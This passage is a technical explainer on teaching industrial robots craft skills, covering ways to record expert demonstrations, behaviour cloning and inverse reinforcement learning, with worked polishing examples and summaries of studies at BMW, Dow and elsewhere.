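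For a polishing robot, one row could be "stop if the part shifts in its fixture". Under sensors, the team would ask whether the robot can detect a shift. Under motion planning, they would need a way to withdraw the tool without gouging the surface, and under communication, a way to show the operator why the robot has stopped. A polisher probably wouldn't mention any of this in an interview, since no polisher would keep polishing a loose part.

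Many cells in the matrix will stay empty, and some expectations will conflict with what the robot does best. For example, a robot that searches for a hole by the most efficient statistical method may seem to wander aimlessly. Leahy and Siu recommend that the team either change the design or tell users about the odd behaviour in advance and explain the reason for it. They believe that the process would reduce redesigns, but they leave its validation to future work. Their worked example, a fragment of a design for a self-driving car, leads to concerns that car developers already had, and they do not claim that these are new. Even so, the matrix takes little enough effort to be worth trying. It can only hold expectations that somebody has stated. For expectations that experts never express, Leahy and Siu recommend shadowing the experts at work or recording demonstrations.

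## Recording demonstrations of the work

Experts can often perform a movement that they cannot describe, so engineers record them doing it. The recording, called a demonstration, gives the robot an example to copy. It may include details that the expert would never mention in an interview, such as how a polisher presses more lightly near an edge. However, it includes only what the sensors detect, and the equipment may change how the expert works.

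An expert can push the robot's arm through the task by hand, control the robot from a distance, use a hand tool fitted with sensors, or do the job as usual while wearing cameras or gloves.

### Guiding the arm by hand

In hand guiding, or kinesthetic teaching, the robot's motors support the weight of its arm while the expert moves it through the task. Sensors in the joints record the path. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (Barekatain, Habibi and Voos, 2024) recommends this method for teaching movements because it is intuitive and needs little equipment besides the robot. The arm can also physically follow any path recorded this way. But the recordings tend to be jerky, and a large arm is tiring to push.

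Joint sensors are poor at measuring how hard the tool presses on the part. If a polisher pushes down with 15 newtons and the surface pushes back equally hard, the two forces nearly cancel and the sensors register almost nothing. An engineer can instead mount a separate force sensor between the expert's grip and the tool, where it measures only the contact with the part.

The polisher can still see and hear the surface, but feels it through the robot's heavy arm. Tsuji, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics*, warn that a robot's response to being moved can interfere with skilled movements. For example, a quick flick of the wrist may be impossible.

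### Controlling the robot from a distance

In teleoperation, the expert controls the robot with a joystick, hand movements or a second arm whose motion the robot copies. Nobody touches the working arm, so its sensors measure only the contact with the part. Barekatain and colleagues therefore recommend teleoperation for tasks that depend on force.

An expert who demonstrates the work by operating a robot remotely cannot feel the surface unless the controls reproduce the forces on the robot. Tsuji and colleagues describe a method that does this, called bilateral control. Without it, a polisher who normally judges by touch has to judge by sight, and will probably press differently.

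Teleoperation can also show whether the robot has the right sensors. If the expert sees only the robot's camera images and still does the job well, the images contain enough information for the task. If the expert keeps walking over to look at the part from the side, the robot probably needs another camera.

A robot's controls take time to learn. In *SiMDex* (2026), a project on industrial assembly, researchers selected 12.4 hours of high-quality recordings from about twice that much material. Most of the rest came from early sessions, when the operators were still getting used to the robot, worked less fluently and made more mistakes. An experienced welder's first recordings would probably look like a beginner's too. A company can use operators who already know the controls, but they may not know the trade.

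### Using a tool fitted with sensors

With an instrumented tool, the expert works by hand while a sensor in the tool measures force and cameras track the tool's position. This disturbs the expert's usual technique much less than moving a robot does and keeps most of the feel of the surface, although the sensor adds some length or weight to the tool.

The movement is difficult for a robot to reproduce. A polisher's wrist gives slightly when the pad meets a bump, whereas a stiff robot arm following the same path would dig in. Tsuji and colleagues report that researchers can measure muscle activity along with position and force to learn how stiff the person's arm was.

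Tracking can also fail when markers leave the camera's view. *Kinematic Interface for the Wild* (2026) describes an existing system with this limitation, which uses a head-mounted camera to track markers on a hand-held gripper. The paper's own kit has only two cameras and printed parts. The tool carries no electronics, so the worker is free of wires, but the kit does not measure force directly.

### Wearing cameras and gloves

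Wearable sensors let the expert do real work at normal speed. Xinhua's *Chinese robots learn their craft from human mentors* (2026) shows a cobbler in Hebei wearing recording gear as he repairs shoes. Over weeks of ordinary work, such equipment can record rare faults that nobody would think to stage.

Cameras record the order of the steps and the look of the part, but not force. Tsuji and colleagues add that the worker's hand often hides the point of contact. Gloves with touch sensors can record some of what cameras miss, although industry has made little use of them. The gloves also cover the fingertips, which is a drawback for a polisher who checks the finish by touch.

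A robot cannot directly copy a video of hands, so software must first work out how the hands moved. *EWAM* (2026) records video and depth with a headset, follows the wrists with a tracker on each, and estimates finger positions from the video. Much of the available footage lacks such measurements. For example, Egocentric-10K, a collection of 10,000 hours of factory work filmed with wearable cameras, does not include hand positions or movement paths (*Zeva-Ego*, 2026).

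Some researchers make the footage easier to use by asking people to move like the robot. *EgoWAM* (2026) compares natural recordings with ones in which the person deliberately matches the robot's actions, height and viewpoint. The matched footage looks more like what the robot's camera will show, but a craft worker who has to keep still for the camera is no longer working normally.

### Tests of teaching methods

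*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared hand guiding, a joystick and hand gestures as ways to teach a robot arm. Eight people aged 24 to 40, most of them new to at least one of the methods, taught the arm three tasks on a test board: picking up a peg and dropping it into a bowl, touching a measuring point with a probe, and wrapping a cable around a fixture. Each task had two or three variants, such as a measuring point behind a door. The participants recorded 168 demonstrations, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times. The table shows how often the replays succeeded and how long the demonstrations took on average.

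| Teaching method | Picking a peg | Measuring with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guiding | 88%, 17 s | 83%, 20 s | 58%, 24 s |
| Joystick | 99%, 26 s | 80%, 39 s | 53%, 61–65 s |
| Hand gestures | 93%, 38 s | 72%, 42 s | 49%, 74–75 s |

The ranges appear where the paper gives two slightly different averages.

The times are more informative than the success rates. Each success rate for the cable comes from only 16 demonstrations, so the gap between 58 and 53 per cent amounts to less than one demonstration. For the cable, hand guiding took well under half as long as the joystick. Participants found it less mentally demanding, and all of them called it the easiest method, although two preferred gestures for future use. People generally understood what they had to do, so most failures came from slips and poor alignment.

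The participants were novices, so the study doesn't show how craft workers would fare. For *Versatile Demonstration Interface*, Hagenow, Kontogiorgos and colleagues (2024) recruited nine people closer to that group through a manufacturing innovation centre. Eight had a background in manufacturing, with an average of 15 years' experience, though several were managers. The researchers built a robot arm attachment that lets people demonstrate a task by teleoperation, by hand guiding, or by detaching it and using it as a hand tool while the robot follows it with a camera.

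The participants first used each method in turn to roll modelling dough over a curved mould, a stand-in for an industrial moulding job. They then pressed 16 fittings into a mould and could switch methods freely. Six of the nine ranked the detached tool first, three chose hand guiding, and nobody chose teleoperation. Several said they could do the job better with the detached tool, and one compared it to using a pencil.

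The method people liked best had the least reliable tracking. The robot's camera sometimes lost the markers on the tool or got stuck while trying to follow it, and some people concentrated on the task and ignored the warning beep. The system also estimated the tool's position only five times a second, which the researchers considered too slow for collecting training data. With hand guiding, people often blocked the camera with a hand or arm.

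The participants thought the choice of method should depend on the job. They suggested the detached tool for crimping wires and delicate work, hand guiding for grinding and drilling, and teleoperation for heavy loads, hazardous materials and soldering, where the robot can scale down a hand movement. They also expected preferences to vary among workers, and one said, "People would pick different methods for sure."

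Both studies found hand guiding easier to use than teleoperation, but neither trained a policy on the recordings, so the easier method could still produce worse training data. An engineer can check this by having the expert record a few parts with two methods and comparing the finished surfaces with the expert's normal work.

### From recordings to a policy

Instead of replaying a single demonstration, imitation learning uses many of them to train a policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The basic method, behaviour cloning, has five steps:

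1. **Record everything in sync.** The engineer logs images, positions, forces and the state of the tool on a common clock. If the force reading lags by half a second while the tool travels at 50 mm/s, the recording puts each force 25 mm from where it occurred.
2. **Clean the data.** The engineer removes failed attempts and long hesitations, and labels the stages of the job.
3. **Form pairs.** Software matches what the robot sensed at each moment with what the expert did next.
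4. **Train the policy.** A neural network predicts the expert's action for each moment, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce its errors.
5. **Run it on the robot.** The robot carries out the predicted action, senses the result and repeats the process until the task is complete.

Tsuji and colleagues give the usual measure of error for the fourth step:

J(θ) = average of ‖π_θ(s_t) − a_t‖²

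Here s_t is what the robot senses at time t, a_t is the expert's action, and π_θ is the policy, with adjustable numbers θ. If the expert pressed with 10 newtons and the policy predicts 12, the squared error is 4. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average squared error.

This measure can favor a bad movement when there are two good ones. Suppose a polisher goes 20 mm to the left of a clamp in half the demonstrations and 20 mm to the right in the others. A policy that always goes left has an average squared error of 800 mm², while one that goes straight at the clamp has an error of 400 mm². Many recent systems avoid this with a diffusion policy. During training, the program adds random noise to the expert's recorded movements, and the network learns to estimate the noise. On the robot, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until it has a usable movement that can pass the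 clamp on either side.

Behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions but does not identify the expert's goal, so engineers must infer it separately or ask about it. A policy trained on perfect polishing may still have no rule for deciding when a part is finished.

### Why small errors grow

A policy can match the recordings closely and still fail on the robot, where its own actions, rather than the expert's, determine what the sensors detect next. Suppose the pad drifts 3 mm towards an edge that the polisher always avoided. The policy has no examples from there, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong and may take the pad further off course, a problem engineers call compounding error.

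A simple model shows why long tasks suffer most. Suppose that at each step the policy has a small chance ε of leaving the demonstrated states and can never return. If it leaves early in a task of T steps, nearly all the later steps go wrong too. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected number of bad steps of about

ε × T²/2,

provided that εT is small. With ε = 0.001, this comes to about 5 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200. Doubling the length makes the damage four times as large. A policy that corrected every error at the next step would average only 0.1 and 0.2 bad steps.

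Researchers disagree about whether planning several movements at once helps a policy. *Stage-Aware and Roughness-Constrained Diffusion Policy for Multi-Stage Robotic Polishing* describes this technique as a way to reduce the build-up of errors, while Tsuji and colleagues warn that it can make the problem worse. Both effects are plausible, because a policy that plans in blocks makes fewer separate decisions but cannot respond to new images until the block ends. As a compromise, the polishing system's policy plans 16 movements, and the robot carries out the first 8 before the policy plans again.

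A more direct remedy is to train the policy on examples of getting back on course. The expert can demonstrate recoveries in advance, and engineers can later add data from the robot's own failures.

### Grinding by example

Ke, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Grinding Skills Learning Based on Geodesic Length Dynamic Motion Primitives*, tested how well a robot could learn grinding from a craftsman. They covered a curved surface with putty and sprayed black paint over it, about 2 mm thick on the left half and 1 mm on the right. The robot had to remove the paint without cutting through the putty.

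The craftsman guided the arm by hand over the area, pressing hard enough to remove the paint. The handle was on the arm, and a force sensor sat between the arm and the grinding tool, so the sensor measured the grinding force separately from his push. The software then built a map of the surface and of the force at each point:

f(u, v) = Σ w_i ψ_i(u, v) / Σ ψ_i(u, v)

The coordinates u and v give a location on the surface. Each w_i is a force value fitted to the demonstration at one grid point, and ψ_i is a weight that shrinks with distance from that point. The force at any location is an average of these values, weighted toward the nearest ones. An operator could choose new start and end points, and the software would generate a path between them with the corresponding forces.

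The robot removed almost all the paint and left the putty intact, pressing harder where the paint was thicker. The researchers cut five samples from the surface and measured an average roughness of 1.5 micrometres after grinding with 400-grit sandpaper. They gave no roughness figure for the craftsman's work, so we cannot tell from this result whether the robot matched him.

The force map also ties each force to a place on the part. If the next part had thicker paint on the right, the robot would still press harder on the left, because its policy had no information about how much black remained, which the craftsman could see. Ke and colleagues plan to add visual feedback on the results of grinding, which could help the robot respond to the paint.

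The paper's other experiment, grinding the edges of an aluminium part, shows how much hand guiding can disturb normal technique. The demonstrator, identified only as an "operator", practised dragging the robot along the edges 200 times beforehand. The grinding tool was off during the demonstration, so the operator had no vibration, sound or changing surface to respond to. The recorded force therefore reflected the operator's idea of the right pressure.

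Several of the same researchers recorded teleoperated demonstrations for the spacecraft polishing project in *Stage-Aware and Roughness-Constrained Diffusion Policy*. They again describe the demonstrator only as an operator, and the training data contained no roughness measurements. When they removed the separately calibrated roughness constraint, successful trials fell from 17 of 18 to 12 on one job and 13 on the other. The demonstrations alone had not taught the policy to reliably choose suitable combinations of force and speed, even though the demonstrator completed about 98 per cent of the steps successfully.

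### The BMW test

Video from worn cameras lacks the robot movements that behaviour cloning needs, but a model can still learn from it how parts move and bend. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of a system that uses such footage. The researchers, from the carmaker BMW and the Swiss start-up mimic robotics, took a model trained on millions of hours of general video and trained it further on 296 hours of recordings of 31 car-manufacturing tasks. In nearly 77 of those hours, people did the work by hand, wearing gloves with wrist cameras and another camera on the torso. The rest came from teleoperated robots.

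In this phase, the model learned only from video. The researchers then trained it to predict the next images and actions, using teleoperated demonstrations that included the robot's movements. One task was to pick foam strut covers out of a bin and place them in a row of slots, yellow side down. After two hours of demonstrations of this task, the robot succeeded in 31 of 40 trials on the last stage. The preprint's text describes these as successes on the full task, but its graph labels them "final stage".

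The success rate was 45 per cent with one hour of demonstrations and 95 per cent with eight. More data brought no further improvement. The better of two comparison methods reached only 82.5 per cent with 32 hours. These figures are approximate because there were only 40 trials at each level. For example, 31 successes in 40 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 62 to 88 per cent.

The two hours also exclude much of the preparation. The earlier video training included recordings of the strut-cover task, so the job was not new to the model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how much practice an entirely new job would need. The researchers also never trained a version without the worn-camera footage, so nobody knows how much those 77 hours contributed.

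The robot did less well at routing a cable along a door panel, the most craft-like of the four tasks tested. It succeeded in 11 of 18 trials, one more than with a simpler method that didn't use the video training. All the tests took place in a cell with uniform lighting and background. The preprint calls the people wearing the cameras "human operators" without describing their experience, so the results provide little evidence about capturing expert judgment. They do suggest that a company can reduce the number of new demonstrations it needs by collecting broad recordings first.

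### Planning a recording session

The engineer should first decide whether to record the job whole or in parts. Barekatain and colleagues recommend whole demonstrations for simple jobs with a fixed order, and separate demonstrations of each part for jobs with decisions or retries. For a tap, the polisher could demonstrate scratch removal and buffing separately, and explain when to go back from buffing to scratch removal.

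Labelling the stages matters because different stages can look alike on camera. In the spacecraft polishing project, removing the part of the policy that estimated the current stage reduced successful transitions between stages from 16 of 18 to 1 of 18 on both jobs.

The expert should do the job by hand first and then practise with the recording equipment. Vanc and colleagues noticed that successful demonstrators seemed to plan the whole task before moving the robot, and that repeated attempts were usually more direct. The engineer can leave the practice runs out of the training data. If the movement still looks unnatural after practice, another recording method may suit the expert better.

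More demonstrations of the same part soon add little. Chisari and colleagues cite earlier research in which covering more objects and environments helped more than repeating the same ones. Barekatain and colleagues likewise advise showing differences in size, shape, weight and material, as well as operating limits such as a cramped workspace. The interviews are a good source of cases to include. A plan for polishing taps might look like this:

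| What to show | Example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal variation | The tap sits slightly turned in its fixture, or the abrasive is half worn | Change several conditions between parts |
| Fault | Grit gets under the pad, or the casting has a pore | Use scrap parts and keep recording until the polisher stops or rejects the part |
| Recovery | The pad has tilted or drifted towards an edge | Put the pad in the bad position first, then start recording |
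| Finishing | One tap needs another pass and a similar one does not | Record the polisher's inspection and verdict as well as the movement |

The engineer should start recording a recovery at the bad position, or cut out what came before, because a policy trained on a recording of the polisher deliberately tilting the pad may learn to tilt it too. Recoveries should also begin from several positions, because a robot will rarely make exactly the mistake the expert staged. For a precise stage, such as fitting a plug, the engineer can mark a via-point, a position the tool must pass through on every attempt.

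The teleoperated recordings in the BMW project lasted about 20 seconds each on average. At that length, two hours would hold some 370 demonstrations, not counting the time to reset the parts. A five-minute polishing job would yield only 24 in the same time, which is another reason to record difficult stages separately.

The engineer should measure each part before and after the demonstration and ask the expert to judge the result. Otherwise, a smooth movement that left a poor finish may end up in the training data as a good example. The engineer should also keep a few kinds of variation out of the training data, such as one tap shape and one level of abrasive wear, and test whether the policy can handle them.

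## Inferring the objective behind a demonstration

A polisher may press with 10 newtons to remove scratches without overheating the metal. Behaviour cloning reproduces the 10 newtons, which is enough while the parts, the tools and the robot stay the same. When one of them changes, the right force may change too, and the robot needs the polisher's objective to choose a new one. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer this objective from demonstrations by finding one under which the expert's actions would have been a good choice.

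### When copying is not enough

On a part with a new shape, a path copied from the polisher's demonstration may lift off the surface or run into a clamp. A worn abrasive cuts less at the same force, so a copied force leaves scratches. A robot that moves faster than the polisher holds a spinning pad over each spot for less time and removes less metal, so it may have to press harder. A robot given the polisher's objective can search for a new movement that achieves it.

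The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares copying a demonstration with inferring its objective, using the example of a driver who crosses a city quickly. A robot that copies the driver learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at junctions the driver never visited. A robot that infers the objective may find that the driver prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference it can apply anywhere. The textbook adds that the best policy for the expert may be wrong for a robot with a different body or capabilities.

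After inferring the objective, the robot must still work out which movement scores best, which takes a good simulation or many trials. For a part that never changes, copying the demonstration takes less work and works nearly as well.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) measured the difference in *Learning Variable Impedance Control via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Force-Related Tasks*, using a simulated assembly job in which a robot had to push a peg into a hole only 0.03 mm wider than the peg. The robot learned from 50 examples at a tilt of −2°, and the researchers then changed the tilt. In one version the robot chose its stiffness (how strongly the arm pushes back when moved off its target), and in another it chose the force directly. The table shows how often three of the methods succeeded.

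| Method | −6° | −4° | −2° (training) | 0° | 2° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred objective, robot sets stiffness | 91.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Copying, robot sets stiffness | 56.0% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 46.7% |
| Inferred objective, robot sets force | 53.3% | 71.7% | 100% | 56.7% | 0% |

All three methods worked at the training angle. Two degrees away, copying the stiffness still succeeded every time, and the inferred objective did better only at the largest changes in angle. In the bottom row, an objective that scored forces did worse than copying the stiffness at every new angle, so the engineer's choice of what to score can matter more than whether the robot copies or infers.

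The comparison also favours the inferred objective, because the robot could practise with it at each new angle, while the copying policy got no further training. The researchers then kept the best three of five practice runs. The expert in this simulation was a controller the researchers had designed, so the test doesn't measure how well the method captures a craft worker's judgment.

### A score made of weighted features

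Most versions of inverse reinforcement learning start from a list of features, which are measurable things the expert might care about. The score of one way of doing the job is a weighted sum:

R(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + w_kφ_k(τ)

Here τ (tau) is a trajectory, the full sequence of positions and actions in one attempt. Each φ_i(τ) is the total amount of feature i in that attempt, such as the heat produced, and k is the number of features. Each w_i is a weight, positive if the expert wants more of the feature and negative if the expert wants less. The engineer supplies the features, and the software infers the weights.

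The software infers the weights by comparing the polisher's average for each feature with the robot's. Suppose the polisher's demonstrations leave 10 points of scratches on average, while a robot that follows the current weights leaves 13. The software makes the weight on scratches more negative, works out the robot's best behaviour again, and repeats this until the averages match for every feature.

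Matching the averages is useful even if the weights are wrong. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the robot's feature averages are within a distance ε of the expert's, its average score is also within ε of the expert's, for any true weights whose squares add up to no more than 1. The engineer can get a robot that performs about as well as the expert without learning what the expert wanted. However, the guarantee covers only the conditions in which the averages match, and they can stop matching when the robot works on a new part.

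Real experts vary from one attempt to the next, so many methods add a model of choice in which the expert picks better actions exponentially more often:

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′))

P(τ) is the probability that the expert does the job in way τ. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The sum runs over every available way τ′ of doing the job, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β (beta) sets how consistently the expert picks the best option. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert becomes almost certain to choose the best option. The software looks for the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable.

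The exponential form is convenient, and it also has the greatest entropy of the many probability models that could reproduce the expert's feature averages. Using it therefore requires as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

Inferring an objective from a demonstration does not guarantee a single answer. If all the weights are zero, every movement gets the same score, so any demonstration is optimal. According to Tsuji and colleagues, many policies can match the same demonstrations in contact tasks, and even more objectives can explain one policy.

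### Two explanations for the same force

Suppose a polisher makes one pass over each of several panels 2 mm thick and can press with 5, 10 or 20 newtons. The engineer lists three features, each measured in penalty points: the scratches left, the heat produced and how far the panel bends. Suppose also that a force of F newtons adds 100/F points for scratches, F points for heat and F points for bending.

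Two objectives fit the behavior of a polisher who usually presses with 10 newtons. Both give scratches a weight of −1. The heat objective also gives −1 to heat and 0 to bending, and the bending objective swaps those two weights. The two objectives produce identical scores on these panels.

The next job uses thinner panels. A plate's stiffness varies with the cube of its thickness, so a panel about 1.26 mm thick bends four times as far under the same force.

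| Force | Scratches | Heat | Bending, 2 mm panel | Score, 2 mm panel (both objectives) | Bending, thin panel | Heat objective, thin panel | Bending objective, thin panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 20 | 5 | 5 | −25 | 20 | −25 | **−40** |
| 10 N | 10 | 10 | 10 | **−20** | 40 | **−20** | −50 |
| 20 N | 5 | 20 | 20 | −25 | 80 | −25 | −85 |

Bold figures mark the best score in each case. On the thin panel, the best force is still 10 newtons under the heat objective, but 5 under the bending objective. If the polisher cares about bending and the robot has the heat objective, the robot will bend the thin panel four times as far as the polisher bent the thick ones. In the opposite case, it will leave twice as many scratches as necessary.

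More demonstrations on 2 mm panels cannot show whether the polisher is limiting heat, bending or both, even at other forces, because heat and bending are always equal on those panels. The engineer should ask the polisher to polish a thin panel. A force of 10 newtons would point to heat, and 5 newtons to bending. If the polisher can choose any force and settles at about 6.3 newtons, equal weights of −0.5 on heat and bending would explain it. The engineer could also put a 2 mm panel on a rigid backing that stops it from bending and see whether the polisher presses harder.

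The choice model quantifies the evidence from one such demonstration. With β = 0.2, a polisher with either objective would press on a 2 mm panel with 10 newtons 58 per cent of the time and with each of the other forces 21 per cent of the time. On the thin panel, a polisher with the heat objective would choose 5 newtons 21 per cent of the time, while one with the bending objective would choose it 88 per cent of the time. Seeing 5 newtons once on the thin panel therefore multiplies the odds of the bending objective over the heat objective by about four. Three such demonstrations multiply the odds by about 70 if the polisher's errors are independent.

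*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect with real objects in place of penalty points. A robot had to learn a preference about a laptop that stood near a cup. Models that learned only from corrections to the robot's movements all tied the preference to the area where the laptop and cup had started, rather than to the laptop. One of the models learned a feature close to the right one once the researchers used examples in which someone moved the laptop away.

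*Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions, because each is ambiguous alone. For example, "stay away" does not specify whether the robot should avoid the laptop, the table or the person. The engineer in the polishing shop could ask whether the polisher worries more about heat or bending, although a skilled worker's explanation may not match what the worker does. The engineer could also distinguish the objectives by asking the polisher to compare two finished panels.

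### Features the expert neglected

A feature that varies a lot between demonstrations is hard to interpret. If the polisher's distance from a clamp ranges from 10 to 60 mm, the polisher may not care about the clamp, or may care but have been too busy with the surface to control the distance.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give every feature its own consistency number β_i:

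P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + … + β_kw_kφ_k(τ))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Because β_i and w_i appear only as a product, we cannot tell from the recordings alone whether an expert does not care (w_i near 0) or was not paying attention (β_i near 0).

Their method instead identifies the features the robot is uncertain about and asks the person about them. It first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Since a spread of 50 mm might be normal for one feature and large for another, it compares this variation with that of simulated robots whose objective either included the feature or left it out. A language model helps limit the questions to features that plausibly matter for the task. The robot then tells the person what it is uncertain about, for example "how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person gives more demonstrations with that in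 mind. In simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm, asking these questions recovered the objective significantly better than asking random ones.

This would not catch the confusion between heat and bending. The polisher pressed with nearly the same force each time, so both features varied little and both would look deliberately controlled. An engineer should therefore check for features that always rise and fall together as well as for features that vary widely.

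### Features missing from the list

The software can give weight only to features on its list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If the list has no feature for height above the table, the software will attribute the push to the features it has, and the robot may change something the person was happy with.

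The researchers address this by estimating β together with the weights. If some set of weights explains the person's actions well, the estimated β is high. If β is low for every set, the person's actions look almost random under any objective, which suggests that the list is missing a feature. The robot can then give that input less influence, and the engineer can look for the missing feature.

A low β can also mean that the expert was careless. Suppose half of the polisher's 2 mm panels have a glued insert underneath, which is not on the feature list, and the polisher presses with 5 newtons over the insert and 10 elsewhere. With the weights from the earlier example, the best-fitting β is about 0.14. The model then predicts 10 newtons half of the time, 5 newtons a quarter of the time and 20 newtons a quarter of the time, although the polisher never used 20. Careless errors would tend to include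 both too much and too little force and occur anywhere on the part, whereas these are all toward less force and occur over the insert. A plot of the errors against position would show the engineer where to ask, "Why do you go lighter here?"

A longer list of features does not fully solve the problem. Bobu and colleagues warn that the more objectives a system can represent, the more easily it will find one that roughly fits, so a missing feature can be mistaken for slight noise. They think only much more varied input from the person would eventually reveal the missing feature. A longer list also has more features that rise and fall together, so each addition may require another demonstration.

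### Experts who differ in skill

The choice model can also account for a demonstrator's skill through β, which is lower for a less skilled person because they pick the best action less often. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so the software can estimate skill only if the engineer fixes the overall size of the weights.

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) estimated the demonstrator's skill and the objective's weights together in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*. They ran 300 simulated cases in which a person steered a mobile robot across a floor with preferred roads, slow zones and forbidden areas. When the software used the wrong skill level, the resulting objective's errors in valuing the robot's situations were about 100 times as large as when the software estimated skill too. The researchers deliberately chose a level far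 from the true one, so a smaller error in skill should have less effect.

They then used recordings of six people who had each drawn up traffic rules for a simulated warehouse and driven a robot through it once. The method rated three of them as more skilled and three as less skilled. One of the lower-rated drivers had taken the second-shortest route and never entered a forbidden area. This drive could have come from a skilled driver who did not care about using the preferred roads, or from a less skilled one who did not care about the forbidden areas. Nobody had asked the drivers for their priorities, so the researchers could not check which explanation was right.

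"Skill" here means acting in line with one's own objective. A polisher who consistently removes too much metal would get a high skill rating, because some objective explains that behaviour well. The engineer still needs rework records and colleagues' opinions to judge whether the objective is good.

Pooling recordings from different experts can also make their differences look like inconsistency. If one polisher presses on thin panels with 5 newtons out of concern about bending and another with 10 out of concern about heat, the objective inferred from their pooled recordings will be a compromise that neither holds. It is safer to infer an objective for each person and pool the recordings only if the weights in those objectives are similar.

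### Separating the path from the speed

*An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary users could teach a robot arm their preferences for carrying an object. The researchers gave the robot one score for its path and another for its speed. The path score depended on height above the table, distance from an obstacle, and the side on which the robot passed it. The speed score distinguished speed near the obstacle from speed farther away.

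The robot first finds the best path and then the best speed along it. With a single combined score, a preference for high speed could make the robot take a longer route, and a preference for a certain area could make it stay there longer to raise its score. People can also demonstrate the path without worrying about timing, and show the speed separately.

After each demonstration, the software updates the weights:

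w_new = w_old + α(Φ_human − Φ_robot)

Φ_human is the feature totals of the person's movement, Φ_robot is the feature totals of the robot's last plan, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the step size. If the person passes farther from the obstacle than the robot had planned to, the update puts more weight on keeping a distance. The weights stop changing when the totals match.

Fourteen people aged 23 to 36, none of whom had used the system before, taught a seven-jointed arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle in three different layouts. In the first experiment, they chose their own preferences and needed an average of 16.5 seconds of contact with the robot before they were satisfied. Most accepted its behaviour in the later layouts without further teaching. One person gave three rounds of feedback in the first layout because the software failed to capture their strict preference about height.

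In the second experiment, every participant taught the same three path preferences: pass on the near side, stay far from the obstacle and keep high. The software learned from one layout, and the researchers compared its paths in all three layouts with the participants' demonstrations. They also tested two decoy paths that each broke one preference.

| Path | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
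| Learned | 14% | 20% | 17% |
| First decoy | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| Second decoy | 27% | 39% | 23% |

The figures give the average distance from the demonstrated path as a percentage of the distance between start and goal. The learned path was closest to the demonstration in every layout, and participants rated it highest. Although the layouts differed in length, the learned path was about 15 cm off in each. That may be acceptable for carrying tomatoes around an obstacle, but a polishing pad that far off could miss the part entirely.

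The Delft researchers also compared their method with a common copying method, which stretches a recorded trajectory to fit new start and end points. Both methods learned from one demonstration that passed close to an obstacle on the near side and slowed down there. In the original scene, the copying method reproduced the path and speed well. In nine simulated scenes with a different start, goal or obstacle position, only the Delft method kept slowing down near the obstacle, and it passed on the correct side every time. It needed up to two minutes to plan a movement, whereas the copying method was instant.

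The researchers had to design the features and tune their settings by hand. They also found that when the preference for staying close to an obstacle was strong, the best-scoring path could briefly hit it. Raising the collision penalty helped only up to a point, because a large penalty began to distort the preferences. For a factory robot, this is a good reason to make "do not hit the clamp" a constraint rather than another weight.

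### Inferring planners' priorities at Dow

Inverse optimisation, a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning, treats the expert's decision as the solution to a mathematical problem whose constraints are known but whose objective is not. Inverse reinforcement learning is better suited to processes that are hard to write down as equations. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies inverse optimisation to production planning at the chemical company Dow. Although the study does not concern robot motion, it is a rare case in which researchers inferred an objective from industrial experts' everyday decisions and then asked an expert about the result.

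The plant makes eight products in a fixed order on a single production unit. The planners decide how long to spend making each product before switching to the next. The researchers interviewed a planner and drew up seven possible costs: one for holding stock, four for having too much or too little stock at the start or end of a production run, one for irregular production cycles and one for gaps in production. The planner could readily name such concerns, but it was unclear how the planners traded them off.

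To infer the weights, the researchers used 70 past plans, 50 for training and 20 for testing, and repeated the analysis with five random splits. For any set of weights, the software can calculate

ε_i = cost of the planners' plan i − cost of the cheapest plan that the constraints allow.

If ε_i is zero, the planners could not have done better by those weights. The software looks for the weights that minimize the sum of the ε_i plus a small penalty that pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. The researchers say only 50 plans were enough because the software does not have to explain the constraints.

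The weight on the cost of holding stock was zero, although this was the only cost with a known price and the obvious one to put in a planning program. A model that minimised it alone predicted much lower stock than the planners kept. An expert planner confirmed that planners never calculate this cost when planning and instead keep stock within set ranges. Holding costs still matter to them, so the zero weight meant only that other listed features already accounted for their behaviour.

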